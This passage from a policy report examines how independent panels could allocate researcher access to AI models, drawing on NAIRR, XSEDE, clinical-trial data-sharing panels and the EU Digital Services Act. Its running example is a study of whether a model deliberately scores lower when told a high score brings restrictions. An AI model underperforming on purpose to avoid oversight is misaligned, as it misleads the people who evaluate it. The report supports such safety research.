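- whether the technical approach is feasible
- whether the team needs what the pilot offers
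- whether the team has relevant knowledge and experience
- whether the team has justified its estimate of resources

Misuse is not on the list. Need is, unlike in the grant programmes at Thinking Machines and Anthropic.

The pilot's themes have changed with the politics of AI. Its first call, in 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and asked for work on testing models, resisting attacks and making systems obey safety guarantees. By May 2024, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, safety was part of one of 13 focus areas. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists six areas, one of which covers "interpretability, security and trust", and none mentions safety by name. The deception study would still fit, and the pilot can also consider projects outside its themes. A public panel still depends on someone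 deciding which questions are important, but the government does so instead of the developer.

Projects that pass the review go to a matching committee, which includes a representative of every organisation that supplies resources. The committee assigns each project to a provider and can reduce the amount requested or choose a different machine if the reviewers suggest this or the first choice is full. Applicants can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from companies and other outside partners only if they want government resources alone, so this option isn't open to anyone who wants a company's model.

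The pilot's estimates of the wait for a decision have grown. Argonne's 2024 notice promised teams that applied by the 15th a decision by the end of that month. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* extended this to the end of the following month, and the guidance from 2025 and 2026 says within three months, plus one to three weeks to set up the accounts. The organisers may have become more cautious, or demand may have outgrown the reviewers' capacity. A researcher who needs only credits could now wait about as long as an applicant to OpenAI's own programme.

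Successful teams have 12 months to use the resources they receive. They must file progress reports and make their results public, and the pilot lists their names, institutions, project titles, abstracts and resources on its website. The pilot does not pay for salaries or other research costs, so it expects applicants to have funding already.

Some centres take back unused computing time, which could have gone to applicants who were refused. *Allocation Reductions*, from the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a Department of Energy facility, describes one such rule. Projects that haven't used their time effectively in the first three quarters of the year lose some of it, and the department gives it to others. The centre found that many projects start slowly while others use up their time early, and that without the rule everyone would be queuing at the end of the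 year.

### Working out what to ask for

The resource estimate is the part of a NAIRR proposal that applicants most often get wrong, judging by how much of the guidance concerns it. Michael and Middelkoop warn that the reviewer is "effectively grading a math problem". One of the answers they consider excellent is a request for access to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The team runs a public data portal with around a million users a month and wants to add a tool based on the model. After testing it, the team expects to need 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them by the million. At the prices in the example, $5 per million for input and $15 for output, the calculation is:

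- input: 50 × $5 = $250 a month
- output: 75 × $15 = $1,125 a month
- total: $1,375 a month, or $16,500 a year

In the example, the monthly total is $1,335 and the request is for $16,000. That error would matter little to a provider, but a strict reviewer might also question the assumptions. If all million users tried the tool, each would get only 50 input tokens a month under this estimate, fewer than 40 words for several questions. The team probably expects only some visitors to use it, and should have stated how many.

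The deception team could present its estimate in the same way. Suppose it runs 1,000 tasks with and without the warning that a high score will lead to restrictions, and repeats each version ten times because a model's answers vary, for a total of 20,000 runs. If a pilot study shows that an average run uses 3,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, the experiment needs 60 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens, which cost $300 and $1,500 at the same prices. An automatic grader that reads all the transcripts adds 160 million input tokens, or $800. The total of $2,600 is well over the $1,000 limit of OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, but small compared with the portal's request.

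The guidance also includes a weak request, for 18,000 hours on a machine with four graphics processors (GPUs) in each node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants support it with figures from similar work that add up to at most 5,600 GPU-hours, and don't explain the difference. They also ask for 40 terabytes of storage for datasets that total about ten. Perhaps they planned a dozen rounds of experiments and needed room for the results, but a reviewer can't approve a plan that the request doesn't describe.

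According to Michael and Middelkoop, other common reasons why proposals fail are:

- The applicants ignore the required format, or put their references in the main document.
- They give no evidence that the method is scientifically sound or has already passed a review.
- They have never worked at the scale they propose.
- They write as if they were applying for a research grant.

A team without experience at the right scale can apply for a start-up allocation, which provides one resource for up to three months. The application is an online form with an optional page of description, and the pilot reviews it within two weeks. The team can then use its measurements to justify a full request.

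### Why a funded project skips part of the review

Reviewers of computing requests spend so much effort on arithmetic partly because someone else has often already judged the science. The reviewers' manual from XSEDE (2019), NSF's national supercomputing network until 2022, describes this division most clearly. XSEDE's Resource Allocations Committee had about 40 members, mostly academics, who served unpaid three-year terms.

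The committee did not review a project's scientific merit again if a national agency or foundation was already funding it after an independent review. Members checked only that the request matched the grant's aims, that its scale was proportionate to the funding, and that the team had enough people to do the work. They then applied three criteria: whether the methods suited the research objectives, whether the planned experiments were necessary and sufficient to answer the question, and whether the project would use the machine efficiently.

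A second scientific review would have used up volunteers' time and rejected good projects by chance. If two panels each recognised a good project seven times out of ten, and their mistakes were independent, only 49% of good projects would pass both. The government would then be funding many good studies that never got the computer time they needed.

A project without such a grant could still apply. The committee then considered its intellectual merit as well as its computing plan when making a recommendation. ACCESS, the NSF programme that replaced XSEDE, does not require prior funding either, and it allocates some of the same machines as NAIRR. The NAIRR pilot is less formal. Applicants can cite an earlier peer review or make the scientific case themselves, and those who do neither risk rejection.

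The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) is stricter. Its panel considers large requests from American university researchers whose projects have NSF support, and its review criteria, NSF NCAR's *CHAP*, rule out reviewing the science again. If the applicants' methods are so inefficient that they would waste public resources, the panel can refuse the request until they answer its concerns. For a continuing project, it also considers whether the team's earlier estimates were accurate and what the team published.

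| | NAIRR pilot | XSEDE committee (2019) | NCAR panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | US-based researchers and educators | Faculty and full-time researchers at US institutions | US university researchers with NSF-supported projects in atmospheric and related sciences |
| Who reviews | Two or more reviewers, including volunteers | Two to four committee members; two staff experts for small requests | The panel, supported by the centre's staff |
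| Is the science judged? | Yes, though an earlier review helps | Only if no merit-reviewed grant supports the project | No |
| Role of the resource provider | Sits on the committee that matches projects to resources | May observe, and answer questions when asked | Receives the panel's recommendations |
| Feedback | Unclear | Written reviews | Written reviews |

These committees do give some weight to science. XSEDE told committee members that scientific productivity was the end goal, and that they could be more lenient about efficiency when few people wanted a machine. But a brilliant idea could still fail for lack of performance data, and an ordinary one would probably succeed if it had a grant and a careful plan. Committees can accept this when a machine is scarce, because other reviewers have already judged the science and wasted hours could have gone to someone else's experiment.

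### How XSEDE handled conflicts of interest

XSEDE asked researchers for proposals four times a year. A team that applied by 15 January had its request discussed in early March, heard the result by about mid-March, and started work on 1 April. Reviewers rated each proposal from Excellent to Reject. When their ratings differed widely, the committee spent longer on the proposal, and the written review had to include a summary of the discussion so that the applicants could understand the outcome.

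Members could not review proposals from their own institution, from anyone they had collaborated with in the past four years, or from anyone who had been their thesis adviser or student in the past ten years. Applicants could also name people who should not review their requests. A member whose own request was up for discussion had to miss the whole meeting, because the other members might have judged a colleague too leniently or a rival too harshly.

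The rule most relevant to AI concerned the universities and laboratories that ran the supercomputers. Their representatives could attend and help when members asked, but XSEDE's manual treated active participation in the deliberations as a conflict of interest, and the chair could send a representative out of the room. XSEDE thought their participation would make the review less impartial, even though these centres had little reason to care what a project would discover.

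NAIRR gives providers more influence by including them in the matching committee, which needs people who know whether a machine can run the software and has free hours. Reviewers have already judged the proposal by the matching stage, but a provider may still have a say in whether a particular project gets to use its resource. The pilot's guidance does not explain what happens if a provider objects.

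### How the pilot allocates companies' models

Researchers request access to companies' models the same way they request computing time. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* tells them to apply for API access to certain models through the pilot's allocation process, and the January 2026 resource list included Anthropic and OpenAI under "Inference/Model Services". The deception team would submit its three-page proposal, reviewers would judge it, and the matching committee, on which OpenAI would be represented, would consider whether OpenAI's credits suited the project.

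This is an improvement on staff review. Outsiders first judge the proposal by published criteria, so the company sees a project that has already passed. If the company turned the project down, the other committee members would presumably know, but the public would not, because the pilot lists only the projects that receive resources.

The companies' listed contributions also don't include raw chains of thought, unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards. Meta supports research on its Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. A team that could pay OpenAI's bill would gain no further access from the pilot's credits, and the deception team would get its $2,600 but still couldn't read the model's reasoning.

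The pilot's Deep Partnerships offer closer collaboration with a provider and give it more control. Eligibility and proposal instructions resemble those of the ordinary route, but the subjects, deadlines and review timetable vary by partnership. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in credits in 2025 for projects running from October to the following June. It sought work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design. The University of Central Florida's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* says Microsoft welcomed all proposals but was particularly interested in those three areas. Recipients should be ready to publish their results and give follow-up interviews.

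Microsoft names the finalists on its website but not the judges, so it is unclear who chose the winners. The company chose the preferred subjects, and the published terms would let it choose the projects too. Letting the company choose seems reasonable when its engineers work with the researchers, and drug discovery is unlikely to embarrass a cloud provider. The same arrangement would be a poor model for studies of the provider's own products. Deep Partnerships need not involve a company. Granted describes one in which an NSF-funded supercomputing facility gives selected teams access to thousands of GPUs.

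### What developers could copy

The easiest practice for AI developers to copy would be publishing the review checklist. XSEDE gave applicants the same checklist it gave reviewers, including two omissions that could cause a request to fail: leaving out what other computers the team could use, and leaving out performance data. The rule about other computers would suit model access particularly well. An applicant for raw chains of thought would have to explain why a public model, or a downloadable one whose reasoning anyone can read, would not be enough.

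Developers could also rely on other organizations' scientific reviews. If a national agency had already funded the deception study, a developer's staff would need to check only the access, security and practical details, not whether deception is worth studying. This would reveal no secrets and need no new panel. But grants take time to win, and funders' reviewers may know little about what a developer's internal records could show. Independent researchers and small nonprofits would also need an alternative, as XSEDE's unfunded applicants did.

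Small trial grants would also help. The equivalent of a start-up allocation might be three months' access to raw chains of thought from one older model, which would show whether the team could use them and how much staff time they needed. A short trial would be less useful for a helpful-only model, because a criminal could do as much harm in three months as in a year.

Regular review dates and outside reviewers are practical when there are few applications. The pilot makes about 30 awards a month, while Anthropic receives thousands of applications for credits. As requests to XSEDE increased, it sent small ones to two staff experts and large ones to the committee, and it moved the dividing line according to how many the committee could handle. A developer could likewise have its employees decide on $1,000 grants and send requests for deep access to a panel.

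A developer could publish the names of everyone who receives credits for public models, as the pilot does, but naming everyone with access to a helpful-only model would show attackers whose passwords to steal. For those awards, it could first publish only the number and the kinds of institution, then add the names once the accounts had closed.

### What does not carry over

Security is the biggest difference. A bad award by a supercomputer committee usually wastes machine time. A bad award of a helpful-only model could help someone make a weapon, so the team's precautions matter far more than efficiency. NAIRR has some security rules, such as citizenship requirements at certain federal facilities and questions about export-controlled software, but these mostly protect the facilities and sensitive data. Volunteers reading three pages could not judge whether a team would keep dangerous outputs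 safe, so the developer or a specialist would have to check this separately.

A developer would revoke unused access for security reasons, since nobody is waiting to use it. It should therefore close a forgotten account well before nine months.

NAIRR's first call told applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several sites would read the proposals, and the pilot requires open results. Both rules would be hard to apply to research on an unreleased model. Reviewers may be unable to judge a proposal without confidential facts about the model, and the developer will want to check what the researchers publish. A panel could judge the research question and the team on public information and leave the confidential details to the developer's staff, but it could not promise applicants open publication, as NAIRR does.

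The hardest problem is that the provider is also the subject of the research. OpenAI has a stake in whether its models deceive people, whereas Purdue University, which supplies one of NAIRR's machines, has no stake in the results of the calculations run on it. XSEDE's rule about providers would keep OpenAI's staff out of the panel's discussion, but the panel's decision would still depend on the company's cooperation. Hiding the applicants' names would not help much either. A public body could hold the credits and pass them on anonymously, but the developer would still see the questions, and it would insist on knowing who was asking before granting deeper access. Proposals to have NAIRR act as an independent reviewer of safety researchers, discussed in the next section, therefore need the companies' agreement as well as a good panel.

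Researchers who don't need a closed model can use public computing without asking a developer for access. The NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* page describes how a team from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute used the pilot to build Hubble, an open-source tool for studying how language models memorise copyrighted text and personal information. The team did not have to ask any developer for permission, though the results could be awkward for developers.

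## Independent panels between companies and researchers

Drug companies faced a similar problem more than a decade ago, when outside scientists wanted to reanalyse patient-level records from their clinical trials. A company that chose which scientists got access would have struggled to convince people that it had not favoured those likely to reach the conclusions it wanted. Some companies therefore kept the data but let an outside body decide who could use it. A researcher applies to that body, its reviewers judge the proposal, and the company supplies the data if they approve.

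Such a body answers to someone other than the company, but its independence comes in degrees, and four questions help to measure it:

- Who appoints the reviewers? A company that appoints sympathetic people never needs to put pressure on them.
- Who pays them? Company money is tolerable if a reviewer earns the same for a yes as for a no, and if the company cannot easily stop paying after an unwelcome decision.
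- Can the company refuse a request that the panel would approve?
- Does anyone publish the decisions? Published refusals, with reasons, let outsiders see how the other three answers work in practice.

### ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com

The British drug company GSK launched ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) in May 2013 so that researchers could request data from its trials. Thirteen more companies joined within two years. In February 2015 the Wellcome Trust, a foundation that funds health research, took over the secretariat of the panel that reviewed requests, and then appointed five new members. The Trust described the panel in *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed* as "completely separate" from the companies.

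The panel now has a chair and three members, and an independent consultant runs the secretariat. CSDR's *Independent Review Panel* lists a clinical professor of global health at the University of Washington as chair, with members including a professor of medical statistics from Liverpool and a public member who has worked on patient involvement in research. The secretariat can consult specialists in a particular disease.

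CSDR's *Review of Requests* describes a three-stage review. The secretariat first checks that the form is complete, that the team includes a statistician and that the researchers plan to publish. The companies then check that the study fits the consent patients gave, that the data exist and that the proposal does not compete with their own publication plans. The panel members read the proposal last, and judge the scientific rationale, the methods, the publication plan, conflicts of interest and the team's qualifications. Each member recommends approval, resubmission or rejection, and the chair decides when they cannot agree. Applicants cannot appeal a rejection.

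CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) answers most of the four questions well. The companies cannot influence individual members or change the panel's decisions. They pay for each review and must disclose the payments. The site publishes the outcome of every request, with the reason for any rejection. The charter is vaguer about appointments, stating that the process is independent of the companies but not who makes the appointments.

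Some companies can also veto a request in exceptional cases because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. They must do so before the panel reviews the request, and the site publishes their justification. An early veto saves the reviewers unnecessary work, but it also protects the company, because the public never learns whether the panel would have approved the study. Companies would probably use the veto less often if it came after approval, because it would be more embarrassing.

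Companies have rarely used their veto. According to CSDR's *Metrics*, researchers had submitted 757 proposals by 1 April 2024, and companies had stopped two for a conflict of interest or competitive risk. Another 24 did not meet the requirements, 134 ended because the applicants withdrew or stopped replying, and the panel rejected or sent back 91. Of the 757 proposals, the panel approved 484 (64%), companies had prepared data for 374 (49%), and 129 (17%) had led to a publication. At that point, 162 teams still had access and may yet publish.

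### The YODA Project

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project gives the company less discretion. It began in 2011, when the medical device maker Medtronic asked it to commission two independent analyses of all the trials of a bone-growth product and then open the data to other researchers. Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014 and has supplied most of the data since.

According to Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, Yale sets the criteria and decides every request, and the companies cannot veto a request for data they have agreed to share. The companies cover the whole cost. Neither YODA's reviewers nor the company staff who examine a request see the applicants' names or source of funding.

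Those staff write a "due diligence assessment", which covers whether the variables exist, whether someone must first remove identifying details, and whether the company has already done a similar analysis. They supply facts for Yale's decision, and YODA posts the assessment. When one team wanted to study why patients with advanced cancers failed screening for trials, the company warned that its records did not always give the reason, but the researchers went ahead. Another team asked for all 123 trials then on the list, learned that preparing them would take more than six months, and cut the request to the trials that were ready.

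By August 2018, YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data. It had approved 90 and rejected none, although it sent 36 back for revision. Eight were withdrawn or closed, mostly because the data or software could not support the study, and two were still waiting on changes. Twenty-four requests aimed to validate earlier findings about a treatment, a kind of project a company might have been tempted to refuse.

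Although the panel rejected nobody, the revisions suggest that it did not approve proposals automatically. Researchers probably also hold back their weakest ideas because they know that YODA will post their proposals. Some of the paper's authors work for the two companies and have an interest in a favorable report, but anyone can check the counts against the posted requests.

The programme had approved 431 proposals and led to 157 publications by January 2025, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), an interview with the project's leaders at Yale and Johnson & Johnson. Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* counts 215 publications from 166 projects a year later.

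YODA's main disappointment has been unfinished work. Of the first 82 teams to get access, 19 gave up because they lacked time or the statistical skill to use the secure platform. Many had treated the data as a side project. YODA now checks every year whether each team is still working and still needs its account.

### What the panel never sees

All four questions concern requests that reach the panel, but the company decides what researchers can request. CSDR lets researchers ask about trials that are not on its list, and the companies answer those enquiries themselves. By the end of September 2022, researchers had asked 12 companies about 1,791 unlisted studies, and the companies had turned down 1,034 of them. The two vetoes in 11 years are therefore a poor measure of how much control the companies kept.

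Many of these refusals may have been reasonable. By 2018, researchers had asked Johnson & Johnson about 207 unlisted trials, and the company had declined to share 83 of them. The most common reasons were that the trial was still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier, and that the agreement didn't cover that type of trial. For 11 trials, a partner company had not agreed. But no panel weighs these reasons against the value of the research.

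An AI developer could also let a panel allocate credits for its public models, win praise for its openness, and keep raw chains of thought off the list of what the panel can grant. The Mozilla Foundation's 2024 report found that Anthropic's pledge to the NAIRR pilot already had a limit of this kind, since it excluded evaluations of Claude and other research on the model.

A panel agreement should therefore cover the list as well as the requests. At a minimum, the developer could publish which kinds of access it has left out and let the panel comment on them each year.

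### Social media data

Social media companies were slower to let outsiders choose who got access, and their best-known attempt failed despite having a sound panel. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook's data on elections and democracy. Charitable foundations paid for the research. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, ran the peer review, and Facebook had no part in choosing the winners.

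The Social Science Research Council announced the first Social Science One grants in April 2019, but the data did not arrive. Facebook had trouble reconciling the release with privacy law and its promises to users, and that summer the funders threatened to pull out. In February 2020 the company released a dataset with statistical noise added to protect individuals. Social Science One would have scored well on how reviewers were appointed and paid and on who held a veto. It stalled because Facebook had no enforceable duty to deliver the data after reviewers approved a project.

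Facebook's parent company, Meta, later used the University of Michigan as the intermediary for the data behind the studies of the 2020 US election, which a later section covers. When Meta opened its Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts, researchers applied for access through ICPSR, the university's archive of social science data. ICPSR checked whether applicants qualified, and Meta decided what the library contained.

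### Regulators as reviewers

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers demand internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to minors. National regulators, not the companies, decide on the requests. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that the regulators vet the researchers and act as go-betweens with the platforms. Researchers may apply to the regulator at home, which forwards the request to the country where the platform is based. Many of the largest platforms are based in Ireland.

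The regulator, not the platform, sets the terms of access. Under the European Commission's rules for the procedure, platforms should publish catalogues of their data and suggest terms, but researchers may also request data that the catalogues don't list. This partly closes the gap in the clinical schemes. According to the Mozilla Foundation, a platform can object only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information.

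Applicants must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by HAKOM, the Croatian regulator. They get only the data that are necessary and proportionate for the study. A legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the Irish regulator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal for requests opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, but the Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the team's own account, lists among the failures its proof of researcher status, its evidence of independence from commercial interests and its security arrangements. On all three, the regulator was judging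 the researchers and their institution.

Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May and that none had yet obtained data, although a Commission official thought the process was improving. The day before, the Commission and several national regulators had met the platforms to get the first requests moving (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

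These are early results from a new law, and a regulator that approved weak applications in its first months could have lost a court case and damaged the whole scheme. But they show that a legal right to apply does not guarantee access. A regulator also has to judge science outside its usual work. The Mozilla Foundation notes that the Act allows an independent advisory body to help with vetting, and thinks such a body could assess a project's scientific merit better than a national regulator.

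### Three proposals for AI

Researchers have suggested at least three ways to bring an outside body into decisions about AI models. The proposals differ mainly in how much power they would take from the developer.

The mildest proposal, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, 2022), called for a review board for foundation models, its term for large general-purpose models such as GPT-3. A developer would publish a call for proposals describing which models were available. A researcher would reply with two or three pages on the study's goals, the access it needed and its ethical and security risks, and would mention any related proposal to another developer. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge scientific merit, importance and the treatment of ethics. They could question the applicant and negotiate a different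 kind of access before the chairs recommended approval, rejection or delay.

The developer would then make the final decision, so the board would by design have no veto. Its influence would come from the community being able to see when a company went against its advice. Liang and colleagues also hoped that shared norms would grow out of many small decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and purpose, much as case law does. This idea is attractive because nobody in 2022 could have written a sensible general rule for access to chains of thought. But such norms need a steady supply of cases, and therefore several developers willing to send them.

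*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes protections for researchers who probe models without special permission. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish good-faith research. Under a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue researchers, and under a technical one, it agrees not to suspend their accounts. The technical safe harbour is harder to write because the company has to tell good-faith researchers from criminals when both send the same requests.

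One proposal was to let universities, government bodies or civil society groups approve researchers in advance. Each partner organisation would get its own API keys from the developer, authorise people in its network and take responsibility for any misuse of its keys. NAIRR could run a pilot, since it already connected developers with researchers. A developer that preferred to approve researchers itself could instead publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time with reasons, and offer an independently reviewed appeal to anyone whose account it suspended.

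The case for outside approval rested partly on a suspicion of favouritism. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application. They based this on informal discussions with colleagues and acknowledged that the sample was skewed. The discussions are evidence of distrust more than of bias, but independent panels are also meant to reduce distrust.

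They also recognized that, under their scheme, a developer choosing its own partners could pick a few friendly ones and leave out its critics. They suggested that NAIRR help draw up the list of partners, starting with academic institutions and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. Liability is another problem. A university might accept responsibility for students who test a public model for bias, but its lawyers would be unlikely to accept it for students who test a helpful-only model.

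Esme Harrington and Mathias Vermeulen made the most far-reaching proposal in a report for the Mozilla Foundation. They argued that developers should not have the final say on who deserves privileged access. An independent programme would select researchers for work before and after a model's release, hand out credits, and authorise deeper access through a special API or a secure environment. The programme could be part of NAIRR or a government AI safety institute, or it could be a separate organisation funded by companies. Some researchers would have continuing access, because monitoring a model over time does not fit a single-project proposal.

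Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that developers would cooperate voluntarily. They noted that the British government's AI institute had failed to get the early access that companies had promised, and suggested a law like Article 40. The institute now tests leading models before release, so that example is out of date. Developers have shown that they will give access to a government body they trust even when the law doesn't require it, although they can still withdraw that access.

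None of the three proposals has been carried out as described. In 2024 both later works still referred to the Stanford board as a proposal. After reading an early draft of *A Safe Harbor*, OpenAI extended its own legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. The delegated approval that the paper proposed has not followed, and company staff still decide on requests in the developers' programmes described earlier in this report. NAIRR does allocate credits for closed models through outside review, but that arrangement was already under way when the paper appeared and does not include deeper access. The EU's Code of Practice now requires developers to publish criteria for outside evaluators, which is a step towards Mozilla's aim, but developers still apply the criteria themselves.

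The table sets the proposals beside the schemes that exist.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Can the company refuse? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDR | Someone independent of the companies; the charter gives no name | The companies, for each review | Some can, before the panel's review | Every outcome, with reasons for rejections and vetoes |
| YODA | Yale | The companies | No, for data it has agreed to share | Requests, company assessments, reviews and decisions |
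| Digital Services Act | National regulators, using their own staff | Part of the regulators' legal duties | Only on two legal grounds | Unclear |
| Stanford review board (proposed) | Unsettled; developers would hold some seats | Unclear | Yes, it makes the final decision | Any departure from the board's advice |
| Safe harbour pre-approval (proposed) | Each partner organisation | Unclear | Partly, by choosing the partners | Unsettled |
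| Mozilla programme (proposed) | A public body or an industry-funded organisation | Public or industry money | No, under a law if necessary | Unsettled |

The AI proposals barely address how to pay for a panel, though the clinical schemes had to settle that question first. If a panel handled only requests for deep access, developers could pay for it through a common fund so that no single company could cut off its funding.

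### Who should sit on a panel

Academics dominate the existing panels. Clinical researchers at Yale review requests to YODA, and when they cannot judge a proposal's merit, they bring in experts unaffiliated with YODA or the company. CSDR's panel also includes a member of the public. Regulators staff the European scheme. Company employees cannot vote in any of these schemes. The NAIRR pilot is less strict, since companies sit on the committee that matches approved projects to resources.

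Liang and colleagues wanted a broader board, with members from universities, industry and civil society and from different demographic groups. They gave developers seats because a board without them might "become untethered to reality", but thought a board dominated by developers would not win public trust. YODA's example suggests that developers can inform a board without having seats on it. Johnson & Johnson's staff contribute what they know in a written assessment that anyone can read, without voting. A developer's employee who sits with the reviewers can also influence the discussion in ways that the published record won't show.

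A public member is useful even on a panel that judges tests for deception. CSDR's members must check that each proposal has a summary a non-specialist can understand, and a lay reader can judge that best. If an applicant cannot explain to an intelligent outsider what the raw chains of thought would reveal, the specialists may have been filling gaps in the argument from their own knowledge.

Government members bring legal authority and experience of handling secrets, but they also bring politics, as the changes in NAIRR's research themes showed. Civil society groups know about harms that computer scientists overlook, but some campaign against the companies whose secrets they would be reading. A developer could fairly object to individual members on that ground, though it should have to give its reasons in writing.

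### The shortage of people without ties

Qualified reviewers without ties to a developer are hard to find. The Mozilla Foundation thought there were so few experts that an independent programme would have to be based in an organisation that already employed some. Even medicine, a much larger field, seems to have trouble filling these seats. Vivli, another platform for sharing trial data, has its own panel, but its *Independent Review Panel* lists the same chair, public member and secretariat as CSDR. Convenience may partly explain the overlap, but the overlap also suggests that few people are both willing and experienced enough to serve.

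In AI the ties are closer and take more forms. A reviewer may have worked for a developer and kept shares in it, co-written papers with its staff, or taken its grants. The least visible tie is the hope of future access, which no disclosure form covers. A researcher who needs a developer's models for the next project has a reason not to offend it. The same hope could also make a reviewer lenient with applicants, who may review the reviewer's own request the following year.

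Panels guard against bias in three main ways: they ask members to disclose their interests, exclude members from cases in which they have a stake (recusal), and hide applicants' identities (blinding). Supercomputer and telescope committees have detailed recusal rules, some of which cover the previous ten years. The clinical panels rely more on disclosure and blinding. CSDR's panel members serve in a personal capacity, and its companies disclose what they pay them. Applicants must also declare their conflicts of interest, and reviewers consider how the applicants plan to manage them.

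Recusal works much better for a panel that serves several developers than for one that serves a single developer, because its members' ties can be spread across companies. If 12 reviewers handle requests to four developers, and each has a disqualifying tie to one of them, spread evenly, nine reviewers can judge each request. If each has ties to three of the four, only three can, which is the minimum for a decision at CSDR. If most members of a single-developer panel had worked with that company, the panel would have to relax its rules or stop reviewing requests.

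A panel shared by several companies can also be biased towards approving requests, because a reviewer with ties to Anthropic has a reason to approve studies that could embarrass OpenAI. Panels should therefore treat employment by any developer as a conflict, including competitors of the one receiving the request. This further shrinks the pool of eligible reviewers. A workable compromise might bar current employees and shareholders of any developer from the panel, bar recent collaborators only from reviewing requests to the company they worked with, and publish all reviewers' interests so that others can judge any remaining conflicts.

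YODA's practice of hiding applicants' names from reviewers is harder to copy. YODA can do this because its secure platform limits what a dishonest researcher could do with the data, but an AI developer would insist on names before granting deeper access. The panel could judge the scientific case without names, then pass successful proposals to a separate team that checks identity and security. Reviewers in a small field will often guess who wrote a proposal, but a guess influences them less than seeing a famous name.

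### Objections

A panel need not add more than a few weeks to a request, although delay is usually the first objection critics raise. Most of the delay comes from legal and technical work that a developer would have to do anyway. For proposals that reached CSDR in 2021, the panel took one month on average, while checks by its secretariat and the companies took two. Lawyers then had to agree a contract, and the companies had to prepare the data. The four teams recorded as reaching the data waited five and a half months on average, and the panel accounted for less than a fifth of that. YODA aims to decide within 30 days and to provide the data within 30 days of the researcher signing the agreement. The Irish regulator, by contrast, took nearly four months to refuse the TikTok request.

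Developers might worry more about leaks. As of 2018, YODA knew of no case in which a researcher had passed on its data, and its reviewers judge proposals without handling patient records. But a proposal to reanalyse a drug trial contains nothing dangerous, so YODA can post it in full. Reviewers of hazardous AI proposals would need vetting and a secure place to read them. The panel could publish a short summary at the time and the full proposal later, or never for the most dangerous proposals. This would fit the rule Liang and colleagues proposed, which makes openness the default and allows secrecy only for compelling reasons.

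The complaint that outsiders do not know the model is fair, and YODA has the best answer to it. The team that wants to test for deception might ask for chains of thought from a model that OpenAI is about to retire, or for records that OpenAI never kept. OpenAI's staff could point this out in a published assessment, and the team could change its request or accept the limits, as the cancer researchers did. OpenAI would have to state its technical objections in a form that other experts could check. If it wrote that extracting records would take six months, a reviewer who had built similar systems could ask why.

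The strongest objection to independent panels is that the company can still withdraw. Medtronic stopped offering its data in 2015, after receiving only four requests in total and none for more than a year. Closing a little-used service was reasonable, but a company could as easily close a popular one. A developer might also stay in the scheme but deliver late, as Facebook did. A fixed-term contract with a delivery deadline after each approval and public notice of every breach would help by making it slower and more visible to leave.

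A law would bind the company more firmly, but the European experience is a reason not to wait for one. Platforms have a legal duty to supply data under Article 40, yet seven months after the portal opened no researcher had received any. Yale has no legal power over Johnson & Johnson, but it had approved 431 proposals by the start of 2025. The voluntary scheme started a decade earlier, and it had a willing company and a catalogue of data in a standard format. A developer and a university could begin building a similar scheme now. If a legislature later made outside review compulsory, it would have reviewers and working procedures to start from.

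## How reliable panel scores are

A panel free of company influence can still choose badly. Its members may disagree so much that the outcome depends on who reads the proposal, or they may agree on a judgment that later proves wrong. Nobody appears to have published a study of either problem in requests for AI access, and developers do not release the reviewers' scores that outsiders would need for one. Research funders and conferences have tested their own reviewers for more than 40 years, and their results are the best guide available.

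### Giving the same proposals to two panels

The most direct test of reliability is to send the same proposals to two separate sets of reviewers and compare the results. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published a well-known test of this kind in 1981, which *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) describes and criticises. They had new reviewers, usually three or four per proposal, rate 150 proposals that the National Science Foundation had already reviewed. The proposals were in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and in each field the foundation had funded 25 and declined 25.

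The average ratings from the two sets of reviewers correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The new ratings would have reversed the foundation's decision in a quarter of cases. Deciding by coin toss would have reversed half, so Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and half on chance.

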